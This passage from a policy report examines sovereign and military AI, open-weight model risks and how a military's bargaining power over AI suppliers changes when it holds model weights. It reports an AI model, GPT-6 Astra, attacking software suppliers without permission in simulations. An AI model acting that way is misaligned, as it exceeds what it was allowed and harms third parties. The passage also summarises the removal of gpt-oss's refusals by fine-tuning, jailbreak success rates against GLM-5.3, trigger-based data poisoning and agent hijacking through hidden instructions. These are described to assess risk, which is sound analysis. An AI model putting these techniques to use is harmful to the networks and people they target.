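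유 (2026), in *네이버는 지휘통제, SKT는 특화 LLM···IT 기업의 '국방 AI' 출사표*, writes that worries about security and control of data restrict the use of foreign AI in South Korean defence, and that domestic firms see this as an opening. The defence ministry has also made "sovereign AI" part of its policy and plans a law on military AI, according to 오 (2026), in *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*.

The competition's original target now looks out of reach. In October the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the National Assembly that the government wanted to bring the models closer to the open-weight models used worldwide. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that officials blame rapid progress abroad, especially Anthropic's Mythos. They plan a separate 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) programme for frontier models, starting in March 2027.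 Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that anyone would keep using the national foundation model if the second programme succeeded.

Bae's new aim weakens one reason for a military to want a national model. If the Korean models eventually match the leading open ones, the defence ministry will have paid for a capability that it could have downloaded. It would still get a model whose makers it knows, and probably better Korean. Knowing the makers could be valuable in a command system, because the strongest open models are Chinese. South Korean researchers have been less wary of Chinese models in the laboratory, where the SALUTE team built its military model on Alibaba's Qwen.

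### The cloud planned with Reflection

A country can also get a strong model that no foreign company can withdraw by importing an American open one. On 16 March 2026, Reflection AI and the retail group Shinsegae signed a memorandum to build a 250-megawatt data centre in South Korea, which would be the country's largest for AI. w.media's *Shinsegae Group joins hands with Reflection AI to build sovereign AI factory* (2026) reports that the centre will run Reflection's open-weight models on Nvidia chips and serve companies and government agencies.

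Reflection had not published a model at the time, and its first, Beam, came out seven months later. In November, *How Shinsegae chief is retooling a retail giant* (No, 2026) still described the data centre as a plan. Shinsegae said it would use the centre for stock management, delivery and analysing what customers buy. None of the announced uses is military, though a cloud for government agencies could later serve defence offices.

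Shinsegae will provide the land and the building, while Reflection designs and operates the equipment inside (Oladimeji, 2026, *Shinsegae Group, Reflection AI to Build 250MW AI Data Center*). A South Korean agency that used the cloud would therefore rent a hosted service from an American company. It could download Beam and run it itself only if it had access to another site with enough chips.

The US government is openly interested in the deal. The Commerce Department runs a programme to export complete packages of American AI, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, attended the signing, as The Korea Times' *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm* (2026) reported. The department also issued the June order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users, and it could presumably issue Reflection a similar one. "Sovereign" here means that the data and the machines would be in South Korea. That protects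 the data from some foreign access, but it doesn't protect South Korea if the American operator has to stop work.

### Which foreign parts matter

Very few countries could build every part of an AI system themselves, so a defence ministry has to decide which foreign parts it can tolerate. Considering how soon it would feel the loss of each part helps it decide.

| Foreign part | What the other side could do | When the military would notice |
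|---|---|---|
| Operator of the computers | Stop the service | At once |
| Licensed weights on the military's machines | Refuse to renew the licence | When the contract ends |
| Chips | Refuse to sell more | When chips fail or a new model needs more of them |
| Open weights already saved | Stop publishing new versions | Gradually, as the model ages |

By this measure the French agreement is much more independent than the Reflection cloud, mainly because the French state runs the computers. Where an open-weight model was made matters least. A French unit with a saved copy of Beam would be safer from interruption than a Korean agency using a Korean model on a cloud run by an American company. Origin matters more for hidden flaws, because a foreign maker could have trained them into the model before publishing it.

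Both countries still depend on foreign chips. South Korea plans to spend 3.9 trillion won of its frontier AI project's 4.7 trillion won budget on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). More than four fifths of the budget for a programme meant to make the country less dependent on American AI will go on American hardware. The chips will keep working once they are installed, but South Korea would need more to train the next model. Upstage is working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, which might eventually reduce this dependence.

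Funding for sovereign AI can also come from abroad. Naver is expanding a data centre in Sejong that it describes as a step towards sovereign AI infrastructure. The Canadian investor Brookfield will provide up to $9 billion of the $10 billion cost and Nvidia will provide $1 billion, according to AAP's *NAVER Partners with Brookfield and NVIDIA*. Investors rarely interfere with daily operations, so the source of the money probably matters less than who runs the machines. It could matter if Naver wanted to give the military priority over paying customers.

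### When the national champion is the only supplier

Army Recognition argues that relying on a national champion, a domestic company that the state favours, gives France more control than relying on American firms subject to American law. It does give France more protection from foreign interference, but France could still find Mistral hard to replace. Mistral will supply the models, fine-tune them on military data and provide the assistants that staff use every day. After three years, it may be the only company that knows how these systems fit together, and it could then ask for a higher price or resist terms it disliked.

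Naver's plans for the Korean military raise the same worry. The company proposes to build a half-finished model from public and unclassified data, then send the model, its tools and its own engineers into the closed defence network to complete it with secret data. The military would keep control of the data and the model. In *왜 네이버가 국방에?*, 최 (2026) quotes a Naver executive who wants the military to pay by subscription rather than in a single purchase. The executive has a good argument, because models age within months and a system that nobody updates soon becomes useless. But a military that relies on a supplier's resident engineers for each improvement would find it hard to switch suppliers, even if it held the weights. Lee (2026), in *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector*, points out that Palantir works in a similar way.

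The usual reply is that a government has leverage over a domestic company that it lacks over a foreign one. It can pass a law, take the company to court, or block its sale to a foreign buyer. It is often a large customer and sometimes an owner. South Korea's leverage is unusually strong. The state decides which teams get chips, and it will fund the frontier programme by taking equity, so it should become a shareholder in whatever the winners build. A foreign lab that dislikes a government's demands can leave the country, but Mistral or SK Telecom would find that very difficult.

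The best test of this reply so far is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was also between a government and a domestic company. The US government had all the powers over Anthropic that France or South Korea has over its own AI companies, and it used or threatened to use several. It could require Anthropic to keep serving the military during the changeover, which no foreign government could have counted on, but it could not make the company accept its terms. Legal power gave the Pentagon time to find other suppliers, but that time would have been much less useful if there had been no others.

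A government's financial hold on a company also constrains the government. A state that owns part of a company loses money when it buys from a competitor instead, and ministers who chose a national champion do not like to admit that it has fallen behind. South Korea already has a mild version of this problem. Its officials doubt that the national competition can reach its goal but are reluctant to abandon it, partly because that could damage the companies that have grown up around it.

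South Korea is nevertheless better protected than France against dependence on a single supplier, because at least five of its companies have built large models and several are competing for defence work. That protection will shrink if the government concentrates its support on the two finalists it expects to choose in February 2027. The defence ministry could help preserve it by continuing to buy from companies that lose, as it may do with Naver.

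France has no obvious domestic alternative to Mistral, so its fallback would probably be a foreign open model. AMIAD could prepare one at little cost because it has the documents and test questions from EvalLLM2025. Each time a new version appears, it could use them to adapt Mistral's models and Google's Gemma or Amazon's Ergo, then compare the results. Having a tested alternative on its own computers would strengthen the ministry's bargaining position when the contract comes up for renewal, even if French officers never used it.

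## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the risks of weights that cannot be recalled

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Armies and their contractors could now keep an OpenAI model permanently, and EdgeRunner AI soon built a military model on one. But OpenAI cannot recall the weights. If criminals or a hostile army misuse a copy, the company cannot see the misuse, switch the copy off or repair it. If gpt-oss has a flaw, every military that adopted it has to find and fix the flaw itself. A government can reduce its own risk by inspecting what it downloads, but once the files are public it can do very little to protect outsiders, who never chose the model.

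### Attacking the model before release

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights in a file of about 65 gigabytes and runs on a single data-centre chip. Goldman (2025) wrote in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable technology secret.

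Developers had usually judged the safety of an open model by how often the published version refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that a determined attacker would retrain the model first. They therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b as such an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning skills, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not have built such a model from scratch.

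The team first removed the model's refusals through reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests and adjusting the weights to make similar answers more likely. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general science questions.

The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material. For hacking, the team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text.

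OpenAI tested whether this training could bring gpt-oss to the "High" level in its safety rules. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI compared the retrained model with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High, and with the Chinese open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, the retrained model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and below it on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was good at answering written questions but worse at practical troubleshooting. On a test of correcting mistakes in published laboratory procedures, every model scored below 42%, the median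 for scientists with doctorates.

The training added little to the model's hacking ability. The trained model scored three points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was small enough to be due to chance. None of the models, including o3, could complete an attack on any of five small simulated networks unaided. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. That suggests a model could become much better at hacking by improving at long tasks, without anyone training it to hack.

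### How far the tests support the release

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High even after this training, and that it added little to what attackers could already do with other open models. The second conclusion rests on an uneven comparison, because the team retrained gpt-oss but tested the Chinese models largely as published. The mismatch probably exaggerated the danger that gpt-oss added, since an attacker could have retrained the Chinese models too.

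If every company considers only the added danger and publishes whenever its model is slightly more dangerous than the last one, open models could reach a catastrophic level of danger without any single release appearing to be the cause. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend also judging each model by its absolute capability. The baseline for comparison rose during their tests, when Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out and proved competitive with the retrained gpt-oss in biology.

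The absolute margin in biology was also fairly small. In July 2025, less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI published safety tests of ChatGPT Agent, a closed product it treated as High in biology.

OpenAI asked the researcher Daniel Kang, SecureBio and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft and unpublished details, and had an hour to question the team. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that they made 22 recommendations and that the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. Among other changes, OpenAI added training on correcting laboratory procedures and a new test that was not available online.

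OpenAI declined three of the reviewers' urgent recommendations. The most important was to give the model better supporting software in all the tests, such as software that has the model make several attempts and choose the best. OpenAI expected little improvement from this, and its partial experiments in hacking had raised scores by no more than four points. The reviewers' concern was still reasonable, because an attacker can keep improving that software for years after a release.

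The company also tried a safeguard that retraining might not easily undo. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved some other biological material. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had better results with filtering in models of proteins. Its October 2026 study, summarised in AISI's list of publications, found the method effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

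### The military response

According to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), WIRED reported on 13 November 2025 that the US military and its contractors were strongly interested in gpt-oss because they saw a chance to customise a model and run it offline. CSET analyst Kyle Miller commented in the article. The translation company Lilt, whose software has to work on air-gapped servers, was among those that wanted an OpenAI model it could install. Some contractors found gpt-oss less capable than rival models.

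OpenAI's own test results suggest why a translation company might have been disappointed. On exam questions in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b answered 81.3% correctly at its highest effort setting and o3 answered 88.8%, so the open model made about two thirds more mistakes. In Yoruba, its weakest language, gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4%, compared with 78% for o3 and 50.1% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The questions test knowledge rather than translation, but a model that struggles to answer questions in a language is unlikely to translate it well. The gpt-oss models handle only text, so an analyst with a photographed document or a recorded call needs another program to transcribe it first.

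OpenAI later offered the military its stronger closed models through GenAI.mil. TechRadar reported that this version of ChatGPT would run on government cloud infrastructure. A contractor whose servers have no outside connection could not reach it there, but could use gpt-oss, whose knowledge ends in June 2024, or another company's open model.

### The lag in hacking ability

The risk to outsiders has grown since OpenAI ran its tests, because later open models are much better at hacking. A company that hosts its model can watch for attacks, block them, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI warns in its July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose these options when they publish the weights. It therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

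AISI measured the lag in two ways. It gave models 70 separate tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to technically minded beginners to those for experts with at least ten years' experience. It also had them attack simulated networks, including one of about 20 machines that would take an expert roughly 20 hours to get through. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Epoch AI made their own comparisons. Epoch AI's appears in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The most recent comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026).

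| Evaluator | Open model | Performs like | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |
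| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights published November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

The tests differ, but all five show a lag of four to seven months. For much of 2025, AISI had measured six to ten months. The lag in hacking is longer than the roughly three months Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro's general ability.

The Kimi K3.1 Pro result is especially important because closed models had made an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April 2026. AISI cautioned in July that its results could not show whether open models would make the same jump. Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models that month. By November, its successor, K3.1 Pro, could match Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three better-defended networks, although neither model completed the hardest one.

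Open models also make attacks cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. Hardware may also become less of an obstacle. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models' performance within a year. That finding was about general performance, so it may not hold for hacking.

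Epoch AI has also tested an open model on widely used software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the period after Mozilla publishes a security fix for its Firefox browser but before users receive it. Using only the published fixes, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to open a web page. The experiment shows that a small group could afford to do this, but not that criminals are doing it.

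Anthropic has complained that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports getting past the model's protections in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique. The same simple techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others have found similar weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks.

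Stronger safeguards would stop some careless or unskilled attackers, but not anyone able to retrain the model, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss, or anyone who downloaded a copy someone else had retrained. What an open model can do without its refusals is therefore the better guide to its danger.

### If the lag holds

The best closed models can now do far more than any model OpenAI tested in 2025. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps for five months to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, while the still older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

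These results are weaker evidence of what the models could do against a defended military network. The simulated company had no staff defending its network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help.

An open model would offer that help to everyone. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the lag remains four to seven months, a downloadable model of similar ability will appear between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. This estimate extrapolates from a handful of measurements and could easily be wrong. The next step may be harder for open developers to copy, or a company may decide that its model is too dangerous to publish. But GPT-6 Astra can already beat Zero Energy, so an open model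 could do the same without matching GPT-6.2 Astra.

An army could use such a model to test its own networks without showing the results to a supplier. But its enemies would have the same model, and hospitals and small companies might have nobody able to use it for defence. The military should therefore count the civilian networks it relies on, such as those of ports and power companies, among the things it needs to protect.

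An army adds almost nothing to this danger by downloading a model that is already public. It adds more if it pays a company to publish a stronger model or lobbies for its release. Whether soldiers should use open models is therefore a separate question from whether governments should encourage their release.

### Hidden faults in a downloaded model

An organisation that adopts an open model also has to worry that somebody may have tampered with it. An attacker can poison a model by planting documents in its training data, which teach it an unwanted response that may appear only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. Much training data comes from the public web, so the attacker need not work for the model's maker, and an American model could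 be poisoned as well as a Chinese one.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of six words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10<sup>24</sup> possibilities, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 30 million years to try them all. An inspector with the weights can improve the odds, for example by looking for words that produce unusual activity inside the model, but finding nothing does not prove that the model has no trigger.

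A maker can also deliberately build in unwanted behaviour, which is the main worry about Chinese models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, though well behind the strongest closed American models. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 helped agents develop attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. But it appeared to resist agent hijacking better than other Chinese open models CAISI had tested.

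Agent hijacking means hiding instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. This result would matter most to an intelligence agency, because it would use AI agents to read documents that an enemy may have written. CAISI's tests can only show how a model responds to attacks its staff thought of, so they can't rule out that Z.ai hid something in the weights.

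Closed American models also show unwanted behaviour. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A customer who rents such a model can test its answers but has to rely on OpenAI or an institute with special access for deeper inspection.

An army that holds a model's weights can run checks that it can't run on a rented model. It can test the model in secret, without the maker learning which questions matter to the army. It can examine the model's internal activity, and it can fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. AISI notes that some safety research requires access to the weights, including part of its own work on how models operate.

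Tampering with the files after publication is easier to detect. The maker can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, and the army can check that its own copy produces the same code. Any change to the file changes the code. This protects against a dishonest download site or a careless contractor, but not against problems already in the maker's original. Some older model formats can also contain programs that run when a user opens the file. An army can avoid those by accepting only formats that store just numbers and labels.

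Adopters also take over maintenance. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss users may need to add their own protections to match those around its hosted models. They also have to update the software that runs the model. An air-gapped network may stay unpatched long after a fix becomes public, and the Firefox experiment suggests that attackers could exploit the flaw in the meantime if they got a file or a person inside the network.

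### The American dispute over restrictions

Woodward and Rogoyski record that by the summer of 2026 Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and companies were lobbying over open weights more broadly. The signatories of July's statement in favour of open weights included companies that sell chips and cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, argued the other side. OpenAI's position was particularly awkward because it had released gpt-oss only a year earlier.

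A ban on Chinese models would mainly help American adopters. It would make sense for a command system or an intelligence agency, where one hidden trigger could do great harm and the buyer can afford an alternative. It would have almost no effect on outsiders, because anyone abroad could still download GLM-5.3 or Kimi. A ban that covered American security researchers could make matters worse. Fasano and colleagues, who worry about GLM-5.3, also accept that its abilities can help defenders secure their systems.

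Limits on what American companies may publish would currently do little to reduce the risk to outsiders, because every open model that leads the hacking comparisons above is Chinese. Washington would give up the American models that the Pentagon is willing to use while leaving the more dangerous ones available. The case for such limits would be stronger if an American open model took the lead, or if China began to restrict its own releases.

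Brookings' worry about regulatory capture applies here, because the labs that want limits would profit from them. But those labs can still be right about whether a particular model is safe to publish.

Some people who favour open models have become less sure of their position. Lambert (2026) revisited the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after "Black October", a wave of serious software flaws disclosed that month. He thinks this was when AI's risks to cybersecurity began to materialise. He is somewhat reassured that more people and money have gone into repairs, though incident responders are under strain. The disclosures are weaker evidence about the risks of open models than about those of AI in general, because researchers and attackers can find flaws with closed models too.

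A narrower rule could require every American developer to attack its own model before publishing it, as OpenAI did, and to withhold the model if it exceeded a fixed level of danger. Independent testers would have to check the work, since a company that wants to publish has an incentive not to try very hard. The level would have to be absolute, because a rule that barred only models much more dangerous than those already available would become looser with each Chinese release.

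### Giving weights to governments without publishing them

If such a rule kept the most capable models private, an army could still ask a lab for the weights. The Pentagon had something close to this with its installed copy of Claude, but the contract limited how it could use the model. A fuller transfer would give a government the right to keep, inspect and fine-tune the model.

For outsiders, this is much safer than publication, as long as nobody steals the files. It could also be better for the army that adopts the model, because a government that pays for a private copy can demand the training code and a description of the data. The government could then look for poisoned documents directly instead of trying to guess a trigger from the weights.

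The price would be high, because the lab would be handing over its most valuable property. The government would also lose the help of thousands of outside users who find and publish faults in a public model. Citizens would know less about a secret military model than about gpt-oss, which anyone can download and test to see what it refuses. A parliament or an inspector general would need access to the secret model and staff who could test it.

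Security would be the hardest part. The file for gpt-oss-120b fits on an ordinary thumb drive, and even a model of several terabytes fits on a few portable disks. If a closed model's weights were stolen, the lab could not recall them, just as it could not if it had published them. A government could probably guard a copy in a few secure data centres, but it could not safely put one on laptops for patrols or in equipment that an enemy might capture, which are among the places where an offline model is most useful. A published model suits those places better, because an enemy who captured the device would gain only the army's own additions.

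## What holding the weights does to a supplier's bargaining power

A military that can run an open model has more bargaining power over a closed lab, even if it keeps buying the lab's model. How much more depends on how closely the open model matches the closed one and how quickly the military could switch. A rival closed lab may do more to lower the price, but it may also insist on the same limits on use. Some of the leverage the lab loses passes to the companies that supply chips, secure clouds and integration.

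### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year's use of a closed model is worth 100 to a defence ministry and costs the lab 20 to supply. A deal then creates a gain of 80. Assume the two sides split it equally, as economists often do when neither has an obvious advantage. If the ministry has no fallback, each side gains 40, so the price is 60, which is the lab's cost of 20 plus its gain of 40.

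Now suppose the ministry could instead run an open model worth 60 to it after the costs of chips, electricity and staff. The ministry can get that 60 without the lab, so a deal adds only 20 to what the two sides could get separately. Each side takes 10 of this, so the price falls to 30 and the lab's profit to 10.

| Ministry's fallback | What the fallback is worth | Gain from a deal | Price | Lab's profit | What the ministry gets |
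|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 − 20 − 0 = 80 | 20 + 40 = 60 | 40 | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| Open model | 60 | 100 − 20 − 60 = 20 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 10 | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| Open model that has fallen behind | 20 | 100 − 20 − 20 = 60 | 20 + 30 = 50 | 30 | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| Second closed lab, worth 95 and selling at its cost of 20 | 95 − 20 = 75 | 100 − 20 − 75 = 5 | 20 + 2.5 = 22.5 | 2.5 | 100 − 22.5 = 77.5 |

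In every row the ministry still buys the first lab's model, so a fallback can save the ministry money even if it never uses it. Nvidia's Nemotron could therefore have improved the Pentagon's terms with OpenAI or Google without running on a classified network, though there is no public evidence that it improved them.

The price rises by 5 for every 10 that the fallback loses in value. A ministry that stores an open model and then neglects it will gradually move from the second row to the third as closed models improve, so the lab can regain its leverage just by releasing better models.

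Slow switching also weakens a fallback. If the ministry would need six months to install and test the open model, and would have nothing to use in the meantime, the open model is worth 30 in the first year instead of 60, and the price rises to 45. Preparing the open model in advance can bring the price back to 30, so the ministry should be willing to spend up to 15 a year to keep the model ready.

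Switching costs can be large even for ordinary software. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Department of Agriculture, which paid $112 million more for Microsoft's office software than it would have paid for Google's, because switching would have cost even more.

### When a rival lab is the better fallback

The second closed lab lowers the price most because its model is nearly as good as the first lab's. But the last row assumes that the second lab would sell at cost, and with only one competitor it might charge more. If it charged 40, the ministry would be left with 55, a little less than with the open model. The second lab is the stronger fallback only if it would charge less than 35.

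The ministry's bargaining power comes only from its best fallback, so if it can already turn to a cheap rival lab, having the open model as well does not lower the price further. The open model does protect the ministry if both labs raise their prices. If the open model is worth 60, the ministry would never pay more than 40 for the first lab's model, because above that price it would do better using the open model.

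Price competition also doesn't remove limits on use that both labs share. Suppose both forbid a task worth 15 to the ministry. The first lab's model is then worth 85 and the rival's 80, and the price is still 22.5, but the ministry is 15 worse off. An open model under a permissive licence has no such limit. If the model was good enough, the ministry could use it for only the forbidden task and rent a closed model for everything else.

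Rival labs may not keep a shared limit for long, because the first to drop it can win the contract. OpenAI won classified Pentagon work by accepting the standard of all lawful use that Anthropic had refused. Competition between labs, as well as open weights, can therefore weaken the limits that suppliers place on a military.

### What a second fighter engine cost and saved

Armed forces have long used second sourcing, keeping at least two suppliers able to provide comparable goods. The best-known American case began in the late 1970s with the F100, the engine that Pratt & Whitney made for the F-15 fighter. *Back to the Future* (Letts, McGinn and Beutel, 2023) reports that the engine had durability problems and that the Air Force and the company could not agree on who should pay to fix them. The Air Force also planned to use the F100 in the new F-16, so it had no alternative engine for either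 fighter.

*The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* recounts how the Air Force at first kept a General Electric engine as a standby, partly to make Pratt & Whitney more responsive. In the early 1980s, the Air Force began making the two companies compete for orders. General Electric won 75% of the first order and Pratt & Whitney 25%, and they competed again each year on price and performance. Letts and colleagues cite estimates that the Air Force saved $2 billion to $3 billion over 20 years and doubled the engines' reliability.

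The Air Force did not get all this from the threat alone, since it went on to buy thousands of the standby engines. A supplier may stop taking a threat seriously if the buyer never seems ready to act on it. A ministry could make its threat more believable by running some real work on the open model.

Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues (2012) calculated in *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition* that two past engine competitions, including this one, had cut purchase costs by 11% to 18%. These figures rely on a guess about what a single supplier would have charged. They are far below the 50% cut in the worked example, mainly because two thirds of the example's opening price is profit. An engine maker must pay for metal and labour on every engine, so it has less room to reduce its price. An AI lab spends much of its money on training, before it has a customer, and can serve one more customer for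 much less. It may therefore give a large discount to keep a contract, but it has to recover its training costs from somebody.

The savings also have to cover the cost of creating the second source. Woolsey and colleagues estimated that a second engine for the F-35 would cost $8.8 billion in 2006 dollars, with about half of that falling while the aircraft were in service. Competition would have had to cut purchase costs by 40% to break even, which they called implausible. If the two makers had also competed for maintenance and support, an 18% cut in the combined cost would have been enough. The Pentagon cancelled the second engine in 2011.

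An open model avoids the largest of these upfront costs, because its maker has already paid to develop it. The ministry still has to pay for a second set of tests, security approvals and trained staff, just as a second engine would have almost doubled the F-35 programme's fixed support costs. Woolsey and colleagues also noted a benefit beyond price, since a fault in one engine would be less likely to ground the whole fleet if some aircraft used another. A ministry with two unrelated models is similarly protected if one turns out to have a serious flaw.

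Second sourcing can go wrong when a buyer guarantees the losing bidder too much. Letts and colleagues describe contractors in the 1980s who realised they could bid high, lose the competition and still earn a good profit on the remaining 40% of the order. A ministry that promises several labs a minimum share of its AI spending could have the same problem. If the ministry holds an open model's weights, it doesn't have to promise the maker anything to keep the model available.

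### Data rights and replaceable parts

A buyer needs technical information to maintain a complex system or hire someone else to. Under US rules, the Pentagon generally gets unlimited rights to designs and software developed entirely with government money, and narrower rights to those a company developed at its own expense. Closed labs developed their models largely with private money, so the Pentagon has to bargain for any broader rights.

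The US Defense Department has often failed to get technical data rights for its weapons. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a study by Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined five programmes, including the F-35 fighter and the Virginia-class submarine. It found that some depended on a single supplier because they lacked these rights, which officials said could raise costs and lengthen repairs. Once a system is in service, the department has few ways to fix this. GAO recommended in 2014 that the F-35 programme write a strategy for these rights, and the programme released one in July 2025.

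Asking for everything isn't a good solution either, because companies charge more for wider rights or decline to bid. A military can also own data that it can't use. Staff in the programmes GAO studied struggled to check whether thousands of delivered documents were accurate and complete.

A defense ministry that holds an open model's weights can run, repair and modify the model, but it can't build the next one without the training code and data. This resembles owning a weapon's manuals and spare parts but not the factory's instructions. American law makes a similar distinction, giving the Pentagon unlimited rights to data it needs for operation and maintenance unless they describe detailed manufacturing processes.

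Bright and colleagues propose contract language that would require a contractor that trains a model on government data to deliver the model with unlimited rights, including the source code and weights. A closed lab would almost certainly refuse this for a fine-tuned version of its best model, because the weights would contain nearly everything that makes the model valuable. A contractor that starts from an open model has much less to lose, so the clause is most realistic for the kind of work EdgeRunner AI did for the US Army. Without it, an army could end up renting a model built on free weights and its own data.

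Rights are of limited use if a new part doesn't fit. The Pentagon tries to prevent this through modular design, which divides a system into parts that connect in standard ways. The January 2026 memorandum on military AI requires architectures that allow "component replacement at commercial velocity" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) found that 14 of 20 weapons programmes used modular design to at least some extent, while others objected to the extra cost and time. GAO recommended a method for estimating the costs and benefits, but a Pentagon representative said in June 2026 that the department was not pursuing one. Programme managers therefore have to decide how much to pay to make switching suppliers easier without a good estimate of the savings.

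AI models should be easier to swap than engines, because most of them take in and return text. Bright and colleagues recommend standard interfaces and containers, which package a program with its supporting software so it can run on different systems. These help get a new model running, but they don't make it behave like the old one. Users who have learned a model's quirks and come to trust it also have to learn again after a switch.

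### Where the leverage goes

Many open-weight models are available, but a few closed labs hold all the models more capable than the best open one. A military that accepts only American models has a narrower range of open models to choose from. A closed lab has the most leverage in tasks that no acceptable open model can do.

The next scarce input is computing power. Nvidia dominates the market for chips that train models. Grogan expects Nvidia to face different competition in chips that run models, where buyers care more about output per dollar and Amazon already makes its own chips. Bright and colleagues point to software from Intel and AMD that makes it easier to move work off Nvidia's chips. A ministry that owns its chips can keep using them during a dispute, whereas one that rents computing power can lose it at short notice, as Reflection could under its lease with SpaceX.

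Secure hosting may be the hardest part to replace, judging by a contract that the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains US Navy ships, gave Microsoft without competition in 2025. NAVSEA's *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions* explains that its engineers had built the system entirely from Microsoft's own cloud tools, and that moving it to another provider would delay the command by at least 36 months. Amazon, Google and Oracle, the other companies on the Pentagon's main cloud contract, all said they could not take over the full system as it stood or in the time available.

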